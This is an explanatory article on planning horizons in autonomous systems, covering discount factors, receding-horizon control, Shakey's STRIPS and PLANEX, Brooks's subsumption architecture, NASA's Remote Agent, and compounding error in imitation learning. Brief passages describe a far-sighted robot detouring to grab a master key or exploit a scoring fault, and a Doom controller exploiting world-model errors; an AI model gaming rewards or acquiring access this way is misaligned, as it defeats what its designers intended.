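# How longer planning horizons changed the failures of autonomous systems

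## What a planning horizon is and how it is measured

A planning horizon is the part of the future that a robot, program or other decision-making system takes into account when choosing what to do. A simple thermostat has none, since it only compares the present temperature with a setting. A chess program that compares positions six moves ahead has a horizon of six moves. Since the 1960s, engineers have built robots, self-driving cars and software agents with longer horizons, mostly because the benefits of useful work tend to come late. They have also let those systems run for longer without a person stepping in.

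The term "horizon" refers to several quantities. Control engineers usually mean the number of steps a controller predicts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the term means how much weight delayed scores get. People who test language-model agents (programs in which a language model acts through software tools) often mean the size of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such agents, found that authors routinely mix up the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and what a system remembers between sessions.

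### One robot, four lengths

*Prototypical Applications*, in the standard textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes a wheeled robot that carries packages, mail and coffee around an office building. The robot is an *agent* because it observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to an action. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, for example +1 for a cup on the right desk and −5 for a collision. The robot's *world model* is its internal account of how the building responds to its actions, such as which way it moves when the wheels turn or how long the lift takes to arrive. Programmers can write that model by hand, or the robot can learn it from data.

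A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the robot picks by running candidate sequences through the world model and comparing the predicted results. In one common method, the planner chooses only the controls and computes everything else by simulating forward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates this method with a boat crossing a river. The planner computes each predicted position from the one before, so small errors in the simulation can accumulate.

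Suppose the robot acts once a second and a coffee run from the kitchen to a lab takes about 200 seconds. Four lengths describe this setup, and the robot's engineers or users can increase any one of them without changing the other three.

| Length | What it measures | The robot's value | Stretching it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | How far into the future the system predicts and compares outcomes before it acts | 20 seconds | A faster processor lets the robot compare routes 60 seconds ahead |
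| Optimisation horizon | How far ahead later rewards still influence what training reinforces | About 100 seconds | Engineers retrain the robot so that rewards 1,000 seconds away still count |
| Commitment length | How long the system carries out a plan before it observes again and replans | 1 second | The robot drives 10 seconds of each plan before it looks again |
| Task length | How long the whole job lasts | 200 seconds | The office manager orders coffee for thirty rooms instead of one |

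Look-ahead and optimisation horizon are the easiest pair to confuse. Look-ahead is computation the robot does while it is working, whereas the optimisation horizon is a property of its training and can be long even in a robot that predicts nothing. For example, a robot might roll to the charger every evening because training reinforced the habit, without ever forecasting a flat battery. The two coincide in some planning algorithms. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that tree-search planners often convert the optimisation horizon directly into a search depth. They also distinguish the horizon a planner uses from the one that defines success.

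Looking further ahead takes more computation. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows how a planner can stack a sequence of controls into one vector, whose length is the number of controls per step times the number of steps. A planner that sets a speed and a steering angle each second must choose 40 numbers to look 20 seconds ahead and 120 to look 60 seconds ahead. The corridor changes while the planner is choosing them. A planner can shorten its look-ahead to save computation, at the risk of a worse plan, and how much it can safely cut depends on the task. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term "effective planning window" for the smallest look-ahead that guarantees optimal choices in a given task.

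Some planning horizons have no fixed length. artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook as the robot example, distinguishes planners that consider a set number of stages, planners that look ahead until they reach a goal, however many steps that takes, and planners that plan to go on forever. One robot can contain all three kinds. Fetching a coffee ends after an unknown number of steps, while the module that keeps the robot stable and safe plans to go on forever.

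People measure task length either by the number of actions or by the time a skilled person would need. The evaluation organisation METR uses the second measure for its "time horizon", the length of job a model completes at a fixed success rate. Jobs that take a person the same time can require very different numbers of actions. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that document-processing jobs that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, whereas software jobs of the same human length need 15 to 25.

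### The discount factor as a horizon

Training usually sets the optimisation horizon through a single number, the discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every step of delay. From time t onward, the quantity that training tries to make large is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

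The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). (If S is the sum, the terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS.) At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, so a robot that earned one point per step forever would have a discounted total of 10, the same as it would earn in ten steps without discounting. At γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, which is why practitioners speak of horizons of about 10 and about 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another interpretation, in which 1−γ is the chance that everything stops at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if it expected to last about 100 steps.

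These horizons are measured in steps, so their length in seconds depends on how often the system acts. A discount factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, which is 2 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 20 seconds for the coffee robot. Rewards beyond 1/(1−γ) steps still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35 percent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, and at γ = 0.99, about 37 percent lies beyond the hundredth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε = 0.05, the horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99, roughly three times the 1/(1−γ) values.

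Changing γ can reverse the robot's choice even when the building and the rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot can hand over the cup it is holding now for 1 point, or first fetch a trolley and deliver five cups 30 seconds later for 5 points. At γ = 0.9, the trolley option is worth 5 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.21 points, so training favours the single cup. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 3.7 points, so training favours the trolley. The switch comes near γ = 0.95.

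Lengthening an agent's planning horizon can change its choice and then change it back. In a toy problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The agent takes this branch only at intermediate values of the discount factor γ, because a very short-sighted agent gives the gain little weight and a very far-sighted one counts the later loss almost in full.

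The change can also be abrupt in less artificial tasks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that optimizes only for reward with one that also optimizes for information. With γ at 0.95 or below, the two behaved alike on simulated diagnosis and gambling tasks. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on gambling. Its advantage depended on making several observations before acting, and heavier discounting made the horizon too short for that. On a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, γ made almost no difference.

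### Planning far and acting briefly

A long plan goes out of date. The usual remedy is *receding-horizon control*, or model predictive control. The robot measures where it is, plans the next 20 seconds, carries out only the first second, then discards the rest and repeats the process. The horizon is called "receding" because the end of the planned stretch moves forward with the robot. If someone steps out of an office, the next plan goes around them, whereas a robot carrying out all 20 seconds of its original plan would drive on as if the corridor were empty.

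The robot discards the rest of the plan, but that part is still useful because it shows whether the first second would lead to a good outcome. Commitment length can't exceed look-ahead, but it can be much shorter.

Robots that learn by imitating people can do better when they commit to several actions at a time than when they replan after each one. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explained much of the reason in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They held the number of predicted actions at 15 and varied the number carried out before replanning from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With demonstrations from a program whose actions depended only on what the robot could currently see, carrying out a single action worked best or nearly so. People pause, hesitate and line things up twice, and a policy that sees only the last two camera frames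 can't tell how long it has been pausing. If it replans at every step, it may pause forever. Giving the policy a longer memory removed most of the benefit of long commitments.

Moving objects complicate matters. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied look-ahead and commitment separately in a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the best look-ahead was about one second. On a real conveyor belt, one version of the model did best when it carried out 5 actions before looking again, and a more heavily trained version did best at 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each plan, so frequent replanning kept returning it to that slow start. These robot comparisons used 15 to 20 trials per setting, too few to settle small differences.

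### Testing in closed and open loop

In an *open-loop* test, engineers play the robot a recording of an earlier run and check at each moment whether the action it chooses matches the recorded one. Its choices have no effect on what it sees next. In a *closed-loop* test, the robot drives in the building or in a simulator, so each action affects the situations it faces later.

The difference grows with task length. If the robot steers slightly too far left, it is slightly wrong every second when tested against a recording, but it still scores well because the next recorded view is always from the middle of the corridor. When it drives itself, the same bias carries it towards the wall, where it sees views that may not have been in its training data and its errors may get larger. Engineers call this *compounding error*, and an open-loop test can't detect it.

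(Confusingly, roboticists also use "open loop" for execution, as Zeng and colleagues do in their title. There it means carrying out a stretch of plan without looking, which is a long commitment length and has nothing to do with recordings.)

### How errors multiply

In the simplest account of why long tasks fail, each step succeeds independently with probability p and any single error ruins the task, so a system completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99 percent per step, it completes 10 steps about 90 percent of the time and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solved this formula for the longest task a system can complete at a given success rate s, which is about ln s / ln p steps. At a 50 percent success rate, raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the longest task about ten times longer,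 from 69 steps to 693.

Real errors violate all three assumptions, and the violations don't all change the completion rate in the same direction. Errors often share a cause. Suppose the robot is perfect on dry days and 98 percent reliable per step when the floor is wet, and half the days are wet. Its average reliability per step is still 99 percent, but it completes 100 steps about 57 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, because the errors all fall on wet days.

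The error rate can also climb during a run. Sinha and colleagues had language models look up a number for each word and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of the best model in that experiment fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a steady 99 percent accuracy per step, it would still have been at 86 percent. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Models did much better at turn 100 with a correct history, which brings the test close to an open-loop one, than with a history full of mistakes. Errors in a model's own history made further errors more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

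An error also doesn't always make the whole task fail. Under the formula, a million-step task has an even chance of success only if the system makes less than one error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that completed a task of that length by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and dealing with errors at each one.

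Khanal and colleagues compared the formula with 23,392 agent runs. Based on Qwen3 30B's score on short tasks, the formula predicted that it would complete 33 percent of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22 percent. They attribute such shortfalls to agents' tendency to stick to a wrong idea. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formula already treats the first error as fatal. Eight of the ten models also did better on the long tasks than the formula predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which completed 85 percent against a prediction of about 74. The long tasks were different tasks rather than repetitions of the short ones, so neither result is a clean test of whether errors are independent. Chen and colleagues call independent error "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

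### More steps, or a longer view

A robot that spills one cup in a hundred will spill more cups on a longer round. These are more failures of the same kind, and better reliability per step, or a person checking halfway, reduces them. But no number of extra deliveries would make the short-sighted robot fetch the trolley. A robot takes that detour once its γ passes a threshold, and it would do the same to fetch a master key, or if the 5 points came from a fault in the scoring. Making that robot more reliable would only help it complete the detour.

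When an autonomous system with a longer horizon fails, it matters which length grew. Some failures become more common because the system takes more steps, while others are possible only when it can look, or collect rewards, far enough ahead. Both kinds have occurred since the 1960s, but it is still unclear which failures belong to which kind.

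## Robots that carried out long symbolic plans, 1966–1999

Shakey was one of the first robots to plan a whole job before starting it. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on it from 1966 to 1972. It was a motorised cart with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and a large stationary computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes five levels of control. The motors were at the bottom, with prepared routines such as "push" and "go to" above them. At the top were a planner called STRIPS and a program called PLANEX, which supervised the robot while it carried out a plan.

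### How Shakey planned

Shakey's world model was a list of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room R1" and "door D1 connects R1 and R2". About 160 statements described its usual surroundings of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. STRIPS described each action the robot could take with an *operator*, which listed the preconditions that must be true before the action, the statements that the action deletes from the model, and the statements that it adds.

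*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example of how the planner STRIPS works backwards from a goal. The robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjoining room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove from its model that a box is already in R1, and fails. Pushing the box through door D1 would achieve the goal, but the robot has to be in R2 to push it. Going through D1 would put the robot there, and the model already meets every condition for that action. STRIPS therefore returns a plan in which the robot goes through D1 into R2 and then pushes the box through D1 into R1.

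| Step | Must be true beforehand | Deleted from the model | Added to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through D1 into R2 | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot in R1 | Robot in R2 |
| Push the box through D1 into R1 | Robot in R2; box in R2; D1 connects R2 and R1 | Robot in R2; box in R2 | Robot in R1; box in R1 |

STRIPS had no fixed look-ahead and searched until it reached the goal. Each step of its plan relied on the ones before it. In the example, STRIPS used the situation it predicted after the first step, with the robot standing in R2, to show that the push was possible.

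If someone has bricked up D1 but the model still lists it as connecting the two rooms, the first step fails and the robot stays in R1. The second step then fails both because the robot is in the wrong room and because the door no longer exists. A twenty-step plan that began by going through D1 could fail at every step. A logical plan can be correct until it relies on a false statement and useless from then on, whereas numerical simulations usually diverge from reality gradually.

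### Finding the part of a plan that still works

Munson (1971), at SRI, argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot must monitor the success of its plan if its software can't fully model its surroundings. One way to do this is to replan after every action, as receding-horizon control does. Fikes and colleagues rejected replanning so often: "Obviously, such a strategy would be too costly". Their timings show why. STRIPS took about 2 minutes to find a four-step plan and more than 12 minutes to find a seven-step one. It found an eleven-step plan only after the researchers let it reuse parts of earlier plans, and that search took almost 6 minutes.

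PLANEX was a compromise. It checked the model after every action, but it kept the old plan for as long as some part of it still led to the goal. For the box plan, it would go through these checks in order:

1. If the box is in R1, stop, because the job is done.
2. Otherwise, if the robot and the box are both in R2 and D1 connects the rooms, push the box.
3. Otherwise, if the robot is in R1, the box is in R2 and D1 connects the rooms, go through D1.
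4. Otherwise, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

PLANEX worked backwards from the goal, so it always chose the shortest remaining part of the plan that could still succeed. If the push failed and the box was still in R2, the second check would succeed again and the robot would repeat the push. If someone had already moved the box, the robot would skip both steps.

The part of a plan from a given step to the end is a *tail*. Each tail has a *kernel*, the set of statements that it needs but doesn't produce. The same statement often belongs to several kernels, so SRI stored all the kernels in one *triangle table*. The table has a row and a column for each step, and each cell lists what an earlier step supplies to a later one. An extra column on the left lists what the plan needs from the starting situation. The table is triangular because a step can only supply later steps. When PLANEX found a false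 statement, it could rule out every kernel that contained it without testing the other statements in those kernels.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces how PLANEX would carry out a plan when the robot's world model is wrong. The robot has to push three boxes together, and STRIPS gives it a six-step plan. The model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that stands in the way, and lists a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unknown one, photographs it and adds it to the model. It tries again, finds nothing where the first box should be, and takes another picture. This shows that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together, and the robot continues until it reaches the closed door.

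The rest of the plan no longer works because the third and fifth steps both go through the door, the fourth happens on the other side, and the sixth needs a box that the fifth was supposed to bring back. No kernel is true any more, so PLANEX calls STRIPS. It passes along every kernel of the old plan as a possible target, in addition to the final goal, so that a short repair can lead back to the original plan. STRIPS finds a five-step route through a third room, after which the robot can carry out the old sixth step.

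Fikes called this an "anticipated scenario", so it explains the design but isn't evidence that the robot managed it. He and his colleagues did report a similar experiment with the real robot. On its way through one room to another, Shakey found a box blocking the second door. By then the researchers had generalized PLANEX's plans by replacing particular rooms and doors with variables, so PLANEX could substitute a different room and send the robot through it without calling STRIPS.

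PLANEX's monitoring was limited because it compared the plan with a model that was only as accurate as the robot's last observation. In Fikes's scenario, the robot doesn't discover that the door is closed until it gets there. PLANEX also couldn't correct its operators when an action regularly failed to have its listed effect. Fikes and colleagues wanted the system to change the description or the action in such cases, but they had no algorithm for this. They noted that this problem arises only with real robots, not simulated ones. Later systems that learn their world models from data address part of it.

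SRI had also made Shakey's surroundings unusually easy to model. According to Nilsson, the boxes were plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, the lighting kept shadows to a minimum, and the floor tiles had no visible markings. Fikes and colleagues gave planning times for five problems but did not report how often the robot finished a plan. The papers show that monitoring could rescue some plans, but not how many would have worked in an ordinary office.

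### Brooks's case against long plans

In the 1980s some roboticists concluded that the design itself was the problem. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, wrote that following a plan without checking its effects was acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. Shakey's PLANEX already made such checks. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further than Kaelbling and questioned whether robots needed plans or a central world model at all.

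Most mobile robots of the time sensed their surroundings, updated a model, made a plan, carried it out and moved the motors, in that order. A robot built this way couldn't run until every step worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead divided the problem into layers by behaviour, a design he called a *subsumption architecture*. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the one above that made it head for distant places that looked reachable. Each layer ran from sensors to motors using small programs that sent each other messages and shared no memory. A higher layer could override a lower one by replacing its messages, but the lower layer kept running, so the robot still avoided obstacles when the higher layer was too slow to produce an answer.

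Brooks's robot spent a few hours wandering around a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks acknowledged that the people moving around it had taken care to move slowly. It backed away from anyone who came near, so two people could herd it through doors. A person crossing the room could also have made Shakey's model wrong, but Brooks's robot had no stored plan to disrupt and handled moving obstacles with a program in its lowest layer.

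In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (1987), Brooks argued that the split between planning and carrying out a plan rests on intuition and that designers might remove planners from every level of a robot. But he expected evidence from working systems to settle the matter. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective on his 1991 essay of the same name, quotes his later complaint that critics took the essay to advocate no representation at all. He instead rejected the assumption that a robot needs an objective model with an entry for each thing in the world.

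The usual reply to Brooks is that some tasks require foresight, and his own robot provides an example. Its third control layer steered by treating the destination as an attractive force and obstacles as repulsive ones. When a sonar error put the destination behind a wall, the two forces roughly cancelled and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, another program detected that the robot was idle and picked a new destination, which got the robot moving again but abandoned the original goal.

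To fetch the box when the door was closed, Shakey first had to drive away from the box into a third room, and nothing it could sense at the door showed that this would help. A programmer could add rules for closed doors and for doors with boxes in front of them, but then the programmer would be doing the planning, and the robot would get stuck in any situation without a rule. The seventh of Brooks's eight levels of competence included plans for changing the world. He had built only the first two levels and part of the third, so his experiments didn't test whether robots could do such tasks without a planner.

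By the 1990s many designers were combining planning with reactive control, often in three layers. A fast controller reacts to sensors, a slow planner makes long-term plans, and a program between them turns the plans into actions and handles small failures. A robot built this way can plan days ahead and still react to an obstacle within a second, even while the planner is searching.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

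NASA tested a system of this kind in space in May 1999. Its Deep Space 1 probe, built to try out new technologies, carried the Remote Agent, software that could operate the spacecraft from a few broad goals instead of the detailed, timed lists of commands that controllers normally sent. For this test, the Remote Agent received only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000).

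The software made detailed plans for one period at a time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe a mission manager that held the long-range goals and selected those for the next "scheduling horizon", typically several days. A planner turned them into a timetable of tasks, such as turning the camera towards an asteroid before photographing it. An executive then broke each task into commands, while a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect faults. If the executive couldn't repair a plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. The planner could also prepare the next timetable while the executive carried out the current one.

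In March 1999, restrictions on the camera and engine forced the team to compress a six-day scenario they had already tested into two days, which made planning harder. The six-day version had spare time between activities, so the planner could fit tasks in without undoing earlier choices. In the two-day version it often had to backtrack, and in some tests it ran out of time before finding a plan. The engineers redesigned the scenario and ran 88 new tests around the moments when a new plan would take a different form. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days.

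The two-day scenario began on 17 May. Engineers had made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. When the executive tried to turn the camera off, the plan failed, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on. The spacecraft went on to photograph asteroids and start its engine. Early the next morning, controllers saw that the Remote Agent hadn't turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the controllers collected more information before stopping the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives met.

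Nayak and colleagues traced this fault to the executive, the code that carried out plans, rather than to the planner. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and a missing safeguard let them reach a certain point in the wrong order. Each then waited for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The plan called for the engine to stop, but the executive froze before giving the command. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this happening. A shorter look-ahead wouldn't have removed the bug, though a longer run gave it more chances to appear.

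The team wrote a fix within a day, but project managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They did accept a new six-hour scenario, which the team designed and tested overnight. It ran on 21 May with the faulty code still in place and met the remaining objectives. During the run, the Remote Agent dealt with three more simulated failures. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, so meeting all of them is weak evidence of how reliably the software would have run a long mission.

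The six-hour run also had an unplanned fault similar to those seen in Shakey. A message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost. They noted that resending such readings at regular intervals would have prevented the mismatch, but they had left this out of the experiment. The incorrect record did not harm the rest of the run.

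## Planning further through an imperfect model, 2010–2026

Programmers wrote the world models of Shakey and the Remote Agent by hand. Many later systems instead learn a world model from data or learn to copy an expert. Learning spares the programmer from listing every door and box, but whatever a system learns from limited data is partly wrong. The harm from these errors depends on how many steps the system takes, or imagines taking, before something corrects it.

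### Imitators that drift off course

The simplest case is *imitation learning*, which uses no world model. A program learns from recordings which action an expert took in each situation. Suppose it chooses wrongly with probability ε in the kinds of situation the expert encountered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that over a task of T steps, the damage can grow with T², rather than in proportion to T as an estimate of about Tε mistakes would suggest.

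Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run and no single step costs more than 1. The imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings no longer help. In the worst case it then acts wrongly for the rest of the task, which costs up to T.

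For an imitator that is 99.9 percent accurate on a 100-step task, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. At the same 99.9 percent accuracy, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items and 284 over 1,000, so a task ten times as long produces about sixty times as many mistakes.

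More recordings of the expert may not help, because they show the same good path again. The 2011 paper proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that collects data on the imitator's own path:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator do the task, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
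4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to T. The error rate ε is measured on all the situations collected, including the difficult ones, so it may be higher than before. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver soon steers back to the middle. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original.

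Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert and a simple controller that steered five times a second. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. An ordinary imitator that got stuck against an obstacle often stayed there because it had no example to follow. DAgger's later rounds included examples of this situation.

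On a handwriting task, DAgger raised character accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Each prediction affected just a small part of the program's next input, so mistakes had little chance to compound. DAgger's drawback is that the expert has to be available throughout training.

### When a shorter horizon beats the true one

A planner with a learned world model can go wrong in a similar way, because it looks further ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into the model. Jiang and colleagues analysed this with a *planning* discount factor, γ, for choosing a policy and an *evaluation* discount factor, γeval, for judging it. With a perfect world model, the only reason to set γ below γeval would be to save computation. They showed that with a model estimated from limited data, a lower γ can produce a better policy, even when that policy is judged with γeval.

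Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit chance patterns in a small data set. If a problem's situations, actions and rewards are fixed but the effects of the actions can vary, one can count the policies that would be best under at least one set of effects. At γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the largest immediate reward (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. With ten situations and two actions there are 1,024 possible policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be best. A far-sighted planner therefore has many more ways to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data.

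The proof that the set never shrinks relies on slowing the world down. If a policy is best at γ = 0.9 in some world, it is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slowed version of that world, where the situation stays the same on ten steps out of eleven whatever the agent does. Every policy that could look best to the short-sighted planner could therefore also look best to the far-sighted one.

The researchers then bounded the *planning loss*, which is the most that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one from any starting situation. If the planner has seen n outcomes of each action in each situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

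Rmax · (γeval − γ) / [(1 − γeval)(1 − γ)] + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

where Rmax is the largest reward per step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the cost of planning with too short a horizon, and the second is the cost of estimating the model from limited data. For γeval = 0.99 they work out as follows.

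| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness term | 90 Rmax | 0 |
| Multiplier on the square root | 200 Rmax | 20,000 Rmax |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 removes the first term but multiplies the effect of estimation error by 100, and the larger set of policies increases that effect further. More data shrinks the square root, so the best γ rises with n.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. No policy can lose more than 100 Rmax, because that is the most any policy can earn at γeval = 0.99. For a problem with ten situations and two actions, at 95 percent confidence and counting all 1,024 policies, the bound drops below 100 Rmax only with about 2,700 observations of each action in each situation at γ = 0.9, or about 270,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is useful for showing the direction of the effect, but an engineer can't use it to choose γ.

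Jiang and colleagues tested whether the best γ rises with more data, using 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size with γeval fixed at 0.99. For each problem they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of random actions, each 10 steps long, which gave at most about 25 observations per action and situation. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies in the true problem. On average, the best γ was well below 0.99 at every data size and rose as the data grew. It also rose with more data within almost all of the individual problems.

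The random problems favored short horizons because each action could lead to five of the ten situations and nearly every action gave some reward, so a planner seldom had to wait long for one. The coffee robot with the trolley would still miss out on reward at γ = 0.9, however little data it had. The experiments support using longer horizons with better models, but the specific γ values wouldn't apply to a task whose only reward comes at the end.

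Limited computation had the same effect as limited data. In another experiment, a tree-search planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs before choosing an action. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward with each sample limit, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A faster processor can therefore make it worthwhile to plan further ahead, even if the world model stays the same.

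Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticised the earlier bounds for ignoring the structure of the task. Their bound includes how much the agent's actions affect what happens next and how much value differs between situations. If actions barely influence the future, planning over a short horizon makes the policy only slightly worse. They also studied agents that can't tell some situations apart, like a robot in a building with identical corridors. In 10,000 random problems with ten situations, they merged situations until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. As they merged more situations, the γ above which the best policy stopped changing tended to fall. An agent that couldn't distinguish any situations did as well with γ = 0 as with any higher value.

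They then trained 150 agents to balance a simulated pole on a cart, without giving them a world model. With exact sensors, agents trained with the highest γ tested, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate sensor noise, agents with a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no value worked. The result comes from only one task, but it suggests that poor information can favour a shorter optimisation horizon as well as a shorter look-ahead.

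### Plans that exploit the model

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which tends to be one whose score is raised by errors in the world model. Random errors therefore do more harm than they would if the planner chose at random. Suppose the coffee robot compares 1,000 routes that are all worth 10 points, and its model misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about 1 point. The winning route will appear to be worth about 13 points, and the extra 3 are error. If the robot looks four times as far ahead and its model makes independent errors at each step, the typical error doubles and the winner appears to be worth more than 16. Choosing a plan that scores well only because the world model is wrong about it is called *model exploitation*.

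*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an example from the video game Doom, using a scenario in which monsters throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. From 10,000 recordings of random play, one neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game and moved it to the real one.

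In early runs, the controller found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. The world model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in the unusual situations that the controller sought out. The controller could also read the second network's internal state, which made the faults easier to find.

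Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks less dependable by adding randomness to the predictions. A setting called *temperature* controlled how much.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had an almost perfect score in the learned game but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which averaged 210. This result is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because the imagined monsters never fired at that setting and any controller would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because they depended on how the controller moved. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real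 game. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 556 in the real game at that setting. At 1.30, the learned game was so unpredictable that the controller learned a more cautious strategy and scored lower.

The controller didn't predict and compare futures while it played, so it had no look-ahead. The exploitation happened in training, when the controller was scored on imagined games that ran for up to 2,100 steps without returning to the real game.

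### Short rollouts from real situations

Another remedy is to predict fewer steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the length of the task from the length of a *rollout*, a run of consecutive predictions from a world model. Earlier methods often started each rollout at the beginning of the task and aimed to cover all of it. Janner and colleagues instead started each rollout from a situation the agent had really been in and predicted only the next k steps, so model errors could build up over only those k steps. They used many of these *branched rollouts* as extra training data.

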